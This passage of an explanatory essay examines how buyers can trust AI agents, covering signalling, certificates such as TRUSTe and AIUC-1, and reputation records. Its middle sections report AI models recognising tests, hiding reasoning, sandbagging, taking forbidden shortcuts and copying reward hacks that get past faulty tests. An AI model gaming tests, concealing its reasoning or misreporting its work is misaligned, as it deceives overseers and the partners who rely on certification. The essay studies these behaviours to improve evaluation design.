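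The numbers depend on assumptions that suit trading cards better than agents. A buyer can inspect a card when it arrives, but the manufacturer may not discover for months, if ever, that a component is the cheaper grade. Kido and Ohtsubo note that if buyers catch only some false claims, the expected penalty shrinks in proportion. If they catch half, the two boundaries in the example fall from 0.57 and 0.86 to 0.29 and 0.57, so sellers have to pay for certification on much smaller deals.

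A card doesn't change between grading and sale, but a dishonest agent can cooperate throughout its assessment and defect afterwards. The model's assumption that bad cards never pass is therefore reasonable for cards but doubtful for the conduct of agents. The closest equivalent to a graded card is a certified batch of components. If an independent laboratory inspects each batch before the manufacturer pays, the supplier's agent can't gain by shipping the cheaper grade, whatever its intentions. However, each inspection carries a fee, and many things that agents exchange, such as advice or confidential data, can't be inspected in batches.

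The penalty for a false claim also works only if the seller can't avoid it by starting again under a new name. An eBay account with thousands of ratings takes years to replace, but an agent can replace its identifier much faster.

The theory also assumes that buyers understand what a signal implies, and AI buyers may not. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which language models sold services to other language models that couldn't judge what they needed. When the agents met only once, they mostly failed to trade. Over 16 rounds, most buyers learned to take part, but they looked for low prices and ignored whether the seller's profit margins gave it a reason to cheat. Reputation had mixed effects on the sellers' honesty and no consistent effect on total welfare. Letting buyers verify which service they had received didn't improve the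 market either. Reputation and verification both work more reliably in experiments with people.

### When AI makes signals cheap

Firms and people rely on many written signals, such as detailed proposals and letters of recommendation. These used to carry information partly because they took effort to write, and AI now removes that effort.

Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, showed early on how this can hurt even those who use the AI. In their example, a professor recommends students to an employer, and half of the students are strong and half are typical. If the employer hires a strong student, the professor gains 10 and the employer gains 1. If it hires a typical student, the professor gains 6 and the employer loses 2. Writing a glowing letter takes effort that lowers the professor's payoff by 4.

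In equilibrium, the professor writes glowing letters for all the strong students and half of the typical ones. Two thirds of the students with such letters are then strong, so the employer breaks even on average by hiring them and is willing to hire only some of them. It hires two thirds. At that rate, a glowing letter for a typical student gains the professor 6 × 2/3 = 4 on average, which equals what the professor loses by writing it. If the employer hired more often, the professor would write glowing letters for every typical student.

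Now suppose that AI reduces the effort of writing a glowing letter from 4 to 1. To keep the professor from praising everyone, the employer has to lower the hiring rate to one in six, since 6 × 1/6 = 1. The professor's average payoff per student falls from 4/3 to 1/3, even though each letter takes less effort. The professor would be better off promising not to use AI, but the employer can't check such a promise.

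Data from Freelancer.com, a site where freelancers bid for short jobs, show a similar loss of trust in writing. In April 2023 the site gave some members a tool that writes a cover letter with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed over 5 million letters from the months before and after. The tool most helped workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored. After its launch, the link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, while the link between a worker's reputation score and a reply grew 22% stronger. Employers had shifted toward evidence that AI couldn't produce, which may make it harder for newcomers to get work.

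But reputation may be a poor replacement. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from the same site and estimated that everything else employers could see about workers, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Before AI, employers valued a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored as much as a $26 cut in the worker's price, and workers who wrote such letters were more likely to finish the job successfully. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a complete loss of this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. In the actual market, however, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed in the months after the tool's launch.

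A signal can still work after it becomes easier to produce, but honest senders may have to put more total effort into it. Suppose that being recognized as an able worker is worth 1 unit of effort, and that a page of careful writing takes a weak worker 0.1 units and an able one 0.06. Able workers have to write ten pages, which takes them 0.6 units, before it stops being worthwhile to imitate them. If AI reduces the effort per page to 0.05 units for weak workers and 0.04 for able ones, able workers have to write twenty pages, which takes them 0.8 units. Their total effort rises because AI halves the effort per page for weak workers but reduces it by only a third for able ones. If AI had halved it for both, able workers would still have spent 0.6 units, and employers would have had twice as many pages to read as before.

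*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models this effect in a market where the companies that sell AI tools also choose their prices and features. In one numerical example, a company improves its tool, and able workers then have to produce 17% more to distinguish themselves from weak ones. The total cost of signalling rises by 3%, although employers can tell the two groups apart both before and after the improvement. The signal can also fail. If weak workers use AI while able ones still write by hand, there can be a range in which weak workers improve their applications at lower cost than able ones. Standing out may then cost able workers more than it is worth, so both groups submit the same work.

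Workers in the model can also offer evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a trial under supervision. Able workers use this evidence first, and if employers can supervise long enough trials, they can tell able workers from weak ones without any written work. Lengthening trials by less than that can make the two groups harder to tell apart. Vaccari constructs a case in which employers start with no trials and learn everyone's ability from written work. Longer trials then reduce what able workers will pay for AI, so the company that sells it changes its product to suit weak workers, and employers can no longer distinguish the two groups. The example shows that this can happen when one company controls the AI tool, but doesn't show that it is likely.

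For the manufacturer, all this lowers the value of anything the supplier's agent can write, including technical documentation and answers to a questionnaire, because a dishonest supplier's agent can now write these as well as an honest supplier's agent can. Evidence that depends on a penalty for lying loses less of its value. It was always easy for a seller to write "near mint", and buyers believed it because of what the seller would lose if it were false. A deposit or a supervised trial run also costs as much as it did before.

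AI may also make inspection cheaper. In the trading-card example, lowering the grading fee from 0.2 to 0.05 would lower the upper boundary from 0.86 to 0.64, so sellers would have more cards graded. Buyers could rely on those grades only if the cheaper inspection still rejected the bad cards.

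## How certificates come to mislead

A certificate separates honest suppliers from dishonest ones only if the dishonest ones find it harder to get. If the certifier barely checks, dishonest suppliers can be more likely to hold one, because they have a lot to gain from looking respectable. The privacy seals that many websites displayed in the 2000s are an example.

### Web trust seals

TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged up to $7,999 a year for a seal that sites could show on their registration and checkout pages. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared seal holders with other sites among roughly half a million of the most popular ones. The data on the sites' behavior came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board included Edelman. Its software entered a new email address into each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also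 installed the sites' programs on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site. It also remained among sites with forms or downloads, which can fail more of SiteAdvisor's checks than simple pages.

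BBBOnline did better, probably because it checked applicants more strictly. They had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. But with only three bad sites among 287, the difference wasn't statistically significant and could be luck. The stricter checks were also slow. BBBOnline had issued only 631 of these seals when Edelman counted, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

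TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that all the others had to change something first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes rated good sites as bad. TRUSTe said that two of the four offenders Edelman had named had left the programme, one had appeared on its list by mistake, and one was still certified. A TRUSTe representative added below the post that some companies had left because Edelman pointed them out. This tends to support Edelman's complaint that the proof of violations came from outsiders. By Edelman's count, TRUSTe had revoked two seals in ten years, and none of 3,416 user complaints since January 2003 had led it to require a change. TRUSTe maintained that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public expulsion of one company.

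TRUSTe's objection to what SiteAdvisor measured has some force, because the seal concerned privacy policies, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Many seals may therefore have been accurate but still misled visitors who took them as a general sign of good business practice. The manufacturer could make the same mistake by assuming a "certified" agent will ship the promised grade.

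The seal also became less reliable over time. By SiteAdvisor's later ratings, none of its 28 holders in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 holders in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (These lists include more sites than the main comparison, which is probably why the 2006 figure is below the 5.4% found there.) Edelman's explanation is that respectable early members gave the seal a good name, and visitors were slow to notice when worse sites began to use it.

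### Why a certifier may prefer to reveal little

TRUSTe's income came from the sites it certified, so refusing a site meant losing a fee. But even a certifier that never lies can profit from telling buyers very little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed this for a certifier without competitors.

Suppose components are worth between 4 and 10 to a buyer, spread evenly, with an average of 7. All of them are worth making, and only one laboratory can measure them. If it publishes the exact value of every component it measures, suppliers of poor components won't pay to have theirs measured. The laboratory then earns the most by charging 1.5, which the better half of suppliers pay, for an average of 0.75 per supplier.

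Now suppose the laboratory publishes only the word "certified" for everyone who pays. If buyers assume that a supplier without the certificate has the worst kind of component, worth 4, every supplier will pay up to 3 for a certificate, because certified components sell at the average price of 7. The laboratory earns four times as much by revealing nothing about quality. If some components weren't worth making, it would need to reject them, which is the minimal standard that Lizzeri's monopolist sets.

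Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but it may matter who chooses the test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, conclude that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate when sellers choose, and that a higher standard would make the market more efficient. Pass/fail marks are common. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically keep exact test results confidential.

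### Making false certificates expensive

Mittal proposes that certifiers of agents should work more like notaries than judges. A testing laboratory would run a public test and sign a full transcript, with everything needed to repeat the run, so anyone could expose an invented result. The signed results would go into a permanent public log. Issuers of website certificates already use such logs, which let others discover certificates that should never have been issued but don't make the issuers honest. Buyers could also compare a laboratory's results with their own experience of the agents it tested, and discount its results if they are regularly too generous.

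The laboratory could also post a bond, which it would forfeit to a cheated buyer if a repeat test showed that it had inflated the result. With the payoffs used here, a false certificate is worth up to 1,000 to a supplier that cheats in 500 meetings, so the supplier could offer the laboratory almost that much for one. If repeat tests expose one false certificate in ten, the laboratory is better off refusing only if the bond exceeds 10,000. Each certificate also needs its own bond, because a laboratory that has already risked its only bond loses little by selling another false certificate.

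Mittal concedes that these measures leave gaps. Repeating tests costs money, and buyers still have to trust the laboratory about abilities that are expensive to retest. A supplier and a laboratory that collude can profit until buyers have enough experience to notice. Buyers can use a public log to detect a made-up score, but not to tell whether the laboratory picked tests its customer was sure to pass.

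TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its seal, and BBBOnline disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman suggests making certifiers legally liable for their worst errors when they haven't taken reasonable care, and requiring them to publish complaints. Certifiers are unlikely to volunteer for liability, because they would have to pay for stricter checks, compensation, or both.

### What certifiers of AI agents test

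In 2025, a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification scheme written specifically for agents. It has more than 50 requirements covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and harm to society. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide by the scheme's first auditor, Schellman, says certification takes most organisations four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the applicant's safeguards and helps close them. It then runs simulated attacks on the agent and checks for invented answers, leaked data, unsafe use of tools and obedience to injected prompts. Finally, an independent auditor reviews the evidence.

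The auditors describe their part differently. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, emphasises reviewing production code, configuration and logs, then sending the agent thousands of hostile prompts. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of governance, policies and operational controls. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement that outside testers check for harmful outputs, including deception, at least every three months.

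Most of these tests check whether someone can make the agent misbehave. The tests for deception come closest to what the manufacturer wants to know, but an agent can pass them and still ship the cheaper grade when an order is large enough to make doing so worthwhile.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser sees several of TRUSTe's problems in AIUC-1. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the applicant decides which agent and which of its tools the certificate covers. The applicant also chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt. AIUC's founders answer that they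 would lose money on insurance if certified agents caused damage. Such losses would work much like a forfeited bond, but only to the extent that AIUC bears them itself.

Other schemes certify firms rather than agents. UL's *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) describe a certificate for how a firm manages AI, with checks every year, or more often if there is a material change. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that Singapore's AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five testing firms in October, after examining their competence, track record and finances. A toolkit launched the same day helps firms check which tools an agent used, what information it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions.

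A British pilot comes closer to testing conduct. Computing & Business' *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (2026) describes a platform that certifies an agent for a particular job. The agent deals with simulated characters, some helpful and some trying to mislead it, and a separate AI model scores its responses. Some of the characters' questions can't be answered from the evidence provided, which shows whether the agent admits this or guesses. A similar platform could put the supplier's agent through a simulated sale where it could profit by shipping the cheaper grade.

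### Agents that recognise a test

A simulated sale is informative only if the agent behaves as it would in a real one. Models increasingly notice when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model can exploit this by underperforming to hide a dangerous ability, or by appearing safer and more cooperative than it is.

In 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested or graded, and didn't always mention this in its written reasoning. A separate Anthropic report that year found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. When a model recognises a test, the result can be useless. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, which the model had often recognised as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).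 The set consisted of many variants of three extreme scenarios, such as an opportunity for blackmail.

A model can notice that it is being tested without gaming the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring found no deliberate underperformance and no long-term strategic deception. However, the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

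Agents can also pass a test by cheating, so a high score may reflect a shortcut rather than skill. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in a set of cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute took forbidden shortcuts. When the testers later asked about the shortcuts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time.

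More tests help only if they differ from each other. Suppose a dishonest agent has a 90% chance of recognising each test, behaves well when it does and cheats when it doesn't. It passes 20 unrelated tests about 12% of the time. If all 20 are variants of one scenario, and recognising one means recognising them all, it passes 90% of the time.

Testers can also make the tests more realistic. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. In this environment, models considered whether they were in a test much less often than they did in the tool it was based on.

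Covert tests mixed in with real deals would work better, because an agent that can't recognise them has to behave well all the time. Suppose one order in 20 is secretly a test. An agent that always cheats gains 1 on each of the other 19 orders and loses its certificate on the 20th, so it loses overall if the certificate is worth more than 19 to it. But covert tests are expensive, because they need real money and a plausible buyer to look like real orders.

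Secret tests also conflict with Mittal's reproducible ones. Suppliers can train their agents to pass any tests a laboratory publishes for others to repeat, but outsiders can't check the laboratory's work if the tests stay secret. The laboratory could publish each test after its last use, but buyers would then learn about a false result only after relying on it.

### New versions under an old name

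A test result describes one version of an agent, and suppliers change their agents often. A new version can be better in some ways and worse in others, as Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1 shows. The model was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also less honest under pressure, and more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low. A supplier that moved its agent to this model might therefore get more accurate reports of finished work but also more false claims about a component, if the agent's instructions called for them.

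Behaviour can change even when the model stays the same. In Anthropic's tests, the safety instructions used on its website improved how the model handled harmful requests. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A certificate that names only the underlying model would not distinguish between them.

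Mittal proposes that all evidence about an agent expire after a fixed time, or immediately if the model behind it changes. Time limits work only if somebody repeats the checks. TRUSTe had promised to recertify its seal holders every year, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2015) said it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. Visitors to those sites could not tell whether a seal was up to date. TRUSTe settled the case for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014).

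If every change ended a certificate and certification took four to eight weeks, as it usually does under AIUC-1, an agent that changed every month would almost never have a valid certificate. Its supplier might even delay a security fix to keep the certificate valid. A cheaper arrangement would repeat only the automated tests after each change and the full audit once a year. AIUC-1 retests agents every three months between annual audits, but Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest retest. The British pilot's platform can repeat a test after a change to the model or its instructions. Under either arrangement, the certifier has to know about the change, which a dishonest supplier won't report.

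### Agents that behave well only when alone

An agent can also change its behaviour without any update, because of what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with tests for their code, including one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code to get around the tests, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass.

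When agents worked alone in Vaid's experiment, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, into teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. After each round, the agents could open a file containing their teammates' code. An automatic check had marked code that passed the tests as accepted and all other code as rejected. Of the agents that saw cheating code marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

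Small differences in the instructions also affected how often agents cheated. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

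Agents copied cheats even when a reviewer had rejected them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. For accepted cheats, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be true. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, since they cited it in their reasoning. They can also learn a working method from the file, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats.

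The effect varied a lot between models. After seeing one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9% with none, and GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 58% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid doesn't treat this as a settled ranking, because another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model.

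Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later work. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen one cheated on a new problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of agents that had seen nothing the first time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This gives the manufacturer a reason to prefer a newly started copy of the supplier's agent to one that has spent weeks in a marketplace.

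Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any verdicts. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% cheated after three rounds. In teams, a warning worked well only if nobody had accepted the cheat yet. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unmarked and 82% when it had been accepted.

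These agents broke a rule in their own instructions rather than cheating a trading partner, so the figures may not apply to the supplier's agent. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Still, a laboratory that tested GPT-5.6 Luna on its own would have certified a model that almost always cheated in some teams.

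Vaid recommends tests in which agents can see the graded work of others. Choosing which agents to test together is difficult because a marketplace of 20 agents has 4,845 possible groups of four, and one new agent adds 1,140 more. A laboratory can test only a sample of these groups, and the most useful sample probably includes some agents whose cheating succeeds.

Vaid's results also suggest a problem with the proposal to publish complaints and failed tests, because agents that read about a cheat may learn how to do it, even if the record describes it as wrong. Vaid leaves open whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them spreading. Until somebody tests this, it seems safer for a public log to list the offender and the penalty but not the method.

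## How a shared record of past conduct sustains cooperation

A record of past deals shows how the supplier's agent behaved when it could have profited by cheating, which a test may not show. The record can also change how the agent behaves next. If later partners will see how it treated the manufacturer, cheating may lose it more in deals with them than it gains in this one, even if it never deals with the manufacturer again.

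Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. A helps B because C will hear of it and be more willing to help A, whereas in direct reciprocity A helps B because B may later help A.

### How many partners must know the record

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out when a shared record makes cooperation more rewarding than defection. Suppose that nearly all agents are "discriminators", which cooperate unless they know that their partner defected last time, and that a partner knows an agent's record with probability *q*. Discriminators get 2 from each other. An agent that always defects gets 3 from a partner that doesn't know its record and 1 from a partner that does, so it averages 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 3 − 2*q*. This is less than the discriminators' 2 only if *q* is above one half.

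The general condition comes from the donation game, where helping costs *c* and brings the partner *b*. A defector saves *c* whenever it could have helped, and loses *b* whenever it needs help from someone who knows its record. Defecting therefore doesn't pay in the long run if *qb* > *c*, or

*q* > *c*/*b*.

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, the threshold is one half, the same as the threshold for similarity in Kundu and colleagues' model.

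Agents must also expect enough deals. A new defector has a clean record until it first refuses to help, so it may receive some help before then. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, an agent either gives or receives in each round, and the average number of rounds must exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). With the payoffs used here, the threshold is 3 rounds if every partner knows the record, 5 if three quarters do, and 11 if only 60% do.

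Word of mouth reaches a smaller share of a larger group. In one simulation, about ten bystanders saw each act, and agents played equally often in groups of every size. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of one of 50 and 18% of one of 100. AI agents could avoid this limit with a shared log that any of them can search before a deal, which would bring *q* close to 1 in a marketplace of any size.

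Cooperation didn't last forever in the simulations, even when everyone knew every record. While all agents cooperate, one that helps everybody does as well as one that checks records, so indiscriminate helpers can spread by chance. Once there are enough of them to exploit, defectors take over, until agents that check records displace the defectors and the cycle starts again. Agents in Frank's model also stop checking once cheats are rare.

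### Why counting good deeds is not enough

In these simulations, an agent's record was an "image score", which rose by 1 when the agent helped and fell by 1 when it refused, whoever the partner was. An agent that refuses to help a known cheat saves 1 unit of payoff but lowers its own score, and the next partner may then refuse it help worth 2 units. It therefore does better to help the cheat. If all agents reason this way, cheats get as much help as anyone else and a good score brings no advantage.

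Nowak and Sigmund noticed that discriminators damage their own scores when they refuse to help. Mistakes make the damage spread. If an honest agent fails to deliver because of a fault, its score falls, then the scores of those that refuse it fall, and so on. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026), later theoretical work showed that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once agents sometimes fail to help when they meant to.

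*Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) states the objection to image scoring more generally. A partner's score does not change how helping or refusing will affect an agent later, so the agent will help good scorers and refuse bad ones only if it is indifferent between helping and refusing.

### Judging an act by the partner's standing

One fix is to stop counting a refusal against an agent if the partner deserved it. Each agent then has a good or bad standing, and how an act changes the agent's standing depends on the partner's. The table compares image scoring with three rules of this kind.

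| What the agent did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Consistent standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good partner | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad partner | Good | Good | Bad | Bad if the agent was good, good if it was bad |
| Refused a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good | Good if the agent was good, bad if it was bad |

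Stern judging is the easiest of these norms to remember, because an agent earns a good reputation by cooperating with partners in good standing and refusing to cooperate with those in bad standing. It also emerged when Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated selection acting on both individuals and groups.

In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that sustain cooperation. If a judgement can depend on the act and on the standing of both agents, there are 256 ways to judge and 16 ways to act, or 4,096 combinations. Eight of these lead to almost full cooperation when mistakes are rare, and no small group of agents that behaves differently can do better. Researchers call them the "leading eight". The last three columns of the table show three of them.

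Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list what all eight have in common:

- Good agents help each other and stay good.
- Anyone who refuses a good partner becomes bad.
- A good agent can refuse a bad partner and stay good.
- A bad agent becomes good again by helping a good partner.

The eight differ only in what happens to a good agent that helps a bad one and to a bad agent that helps or refuses another bad one.

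Glynatsi and colleagues also give an exact test of whether a rule is stable. An agent should help if the resulting increase in its chance of a good standing, multiplied by the value of that standing, is more than *c*, and refuse if it is less. Under simple standing and stern judging, a good standing is worth exactly *b*, because an agent needs help, on average, once between one chance to give help and the next.

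Suppose the log records the wrong standing with probability *μ*. Helping a good partner then raises the chance of a good standing from *μ* to 1 − *μ*, so helping is worthwhile if 2(1 − 2*μ*) is greater than 1. Cooperation can therefore survive as long as fewer than a quarter of the entries are wrong. The same test shows the flaw in image scoring. Helping a bad partner raises an agent's standing as much as helping a good one, so whenever it is worthwhile to help good partners, it is also worthwhile to help bad ones.

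### What the record has to contain

Standing rules require a lot of information. To judge whether the supplier's agent was right to refuse a partner, the manufacturer must know that partner's standing, which depends on how it treated its own partners, and so on. A central registry can avoid this regress by updating both agents' standings after every deal. Without a registry, agents may have to rely on less information. The table shows which records can support cooperation in a large population with the payoffs used here.

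| What a partner can see | Can it support cooperation? |
|---|---|
| Nothing except its own past deals | No |
| The agent's own past moves | Only if agents are indifferent between cooperating and defecting |
| The same, with declining to deal as a separate entry | Yes |
| Both sides' moves in every past deal | Yes |
| Both sides' moves in a few past deals | Borderline |
| The agent's moves towards partners that cooperated | Yes, even from a few deals |
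| An up-to-date standing | Yes |

The economist Michihiro Kandori studied the first case in 1992. Each agent cooperates until another cheats it, and defects from then on. Defection spreads through the population until it reaches the agent that started it, and the threat of this keeps agents cooperating. This works only in small populations of patient agents, and a single agent that always defects is enough to end cooperation.

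Kandori also considered labels that are updated after each deal, as did Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite in 1995. In their model, each agent has a "status", and its next status depends on both agents' moves and current statuses. They proved that such labels can sustain any outcome that gives everyone more than they could secure alone. But their agents never forgive, so the proof fails if the labels contain errors.

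Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, showed that agents can sustain cooperation without recording their past partners' standing if the record contains both sides' moves. An agent stays in good standing as long as every past deal ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. The partner's move can replace its standing in the record because an agent in bad standing always defects. Defecting against a cooperator therefore counts as an offence, while defecting against a defector counts as a justified refusal.

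In one version, an offender regains its good standing after a fixed number of mutual defections. The offender gains 1 by cheating once and loses 1 in each deal it makes in bad standing, so two such deals are enough to deter a patient agent if the log has almost no errors. However, an agent that cooperates and is cheated also loses its good standing, because its deal ended in neither of the two permitted ways.

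Clark and colleagues prove that, in the game used here, cooperation cannot be reliably sustained if the record contains only the agent's own moves. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 whatever its partner does, and defecting damages its record equally whoever the partner is, so the best move is the same against every partner. If agents treat all partners alike, a good record brings no reward, so they all defect.

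The exception is an agent that is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Suppose agents cooperate with everyone whose last move was to cooperate, and with half of those whose last move was to defect. An agent that defects gains 1 now but has a one-half chance of losing 2 in its next deal, so on average it does equally well whether it follows the rule or breaks it. In 2010, Satoru Takahashi used this kind of indifference to show how agents can sustain full cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma.

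In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) studied a population where each agent sees a small random sample of its partner's past moves. They tested how robust this cooperation is by adding a few agents with fixed habits. If defecting gains even slightly more against a cooperator than against a defector, cooperation collapses. If it gains less, cooperation can last, provided agents see at least two past moves. Agents then cooperate if the sample shows no defections, sometimes defect if it shows one, and defect if it shows two or more. In the game used here, defecting gains 1 against either kind of partner, so the game is exactly on the boundary between the two cases.

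Small changes to the deal can therefore matter. If the victim of a cheat got −1 instead of 0, perhaps because it had paid for shipping, an agent would lose 2 by cooperating with a defector, compared with defecting, but still only 1 by cooperating with a cooperator. Agents would then have a self-interested reason to be choosy about whom they cooperate with.

If agents are choosy enough about whom they cooperate with, a record can be a simple count of defections. In the 2020 paper by Clark and colleagues, an agent stays in good standing until its count reaches a limit. If the limit is low, recording errors eventually shut out honest agents, while a high limit lets agents with clean records cheat for a while without consequences. With payoffs of 2.5 for cheating a cooperator and −1.5 for the victim, the best limit keeps up to about 71% of agents cooperating when agents live long and recording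 errors are rare.

Heller and Mohlin find that when partners see both sides' moves in a small sample of an agent's past deals, cooperation requires the cheat to gain less than half of what the victim loses. Here the cheat gains 1 and the victim loses 2, which is exactly half, so this case is again borderline. If partners instead see only how an agent treated those that cooperated with it, cooperation can last in every prisoner's dilemma, because the agent's record doesn't show when it refused to cooperate with a cheat.

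The other simple repair is to let agents decline deals. A supplier that declines an order gains nothing at the buyer's expense, so no agent is tempted to decline a deal with an honest partner. Clark and colleagues show that agents can then punish a cheat by avoiding it, and that a record of each agent's own moves is enough as long as it lists "declined" separately from "cheated". A marketplace for AI agents could easily record the two separately. A completion rate that counts declined orders as failures would bring back the flaw in image scoring, because agents would damage their own records by avoiding cheats.

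All these records must be permanent. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) found in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* that if agents can erase records of their own moves, they never cooperate in an equilibrium where they strictly prefer to follow the rules. A separate danger is that the records may include deals that never happened.

### When partners disagree about who is good

The leading eight strategies sustain cooperation when everyone agrees on each agent's standing. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated cases where agents can disagree. Each agent kept its own list of who was good and bad, saw 90% of other agents' acts, and misread 5% of those it saw.

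One misreading can cause many disagreements. Suppose the manufacturer's agent wrongly believes that a carrier's agent is bad and refuses to help it. Agents that think well of the carrier's agent consider the refusal unjustified and mark the manufacturer's agent as bad. When they later refuse to help the manufacturer's agent, agents that still think well of it mark them as bad too.

Stern judging did very badly, leaving agents with random opinions of each other. Under this rule, two agents who disagree about a partner also reach opposite verdicts on anyone who deals with that partner. Under another of the eight rules, everyone eventually considered everyone bad.

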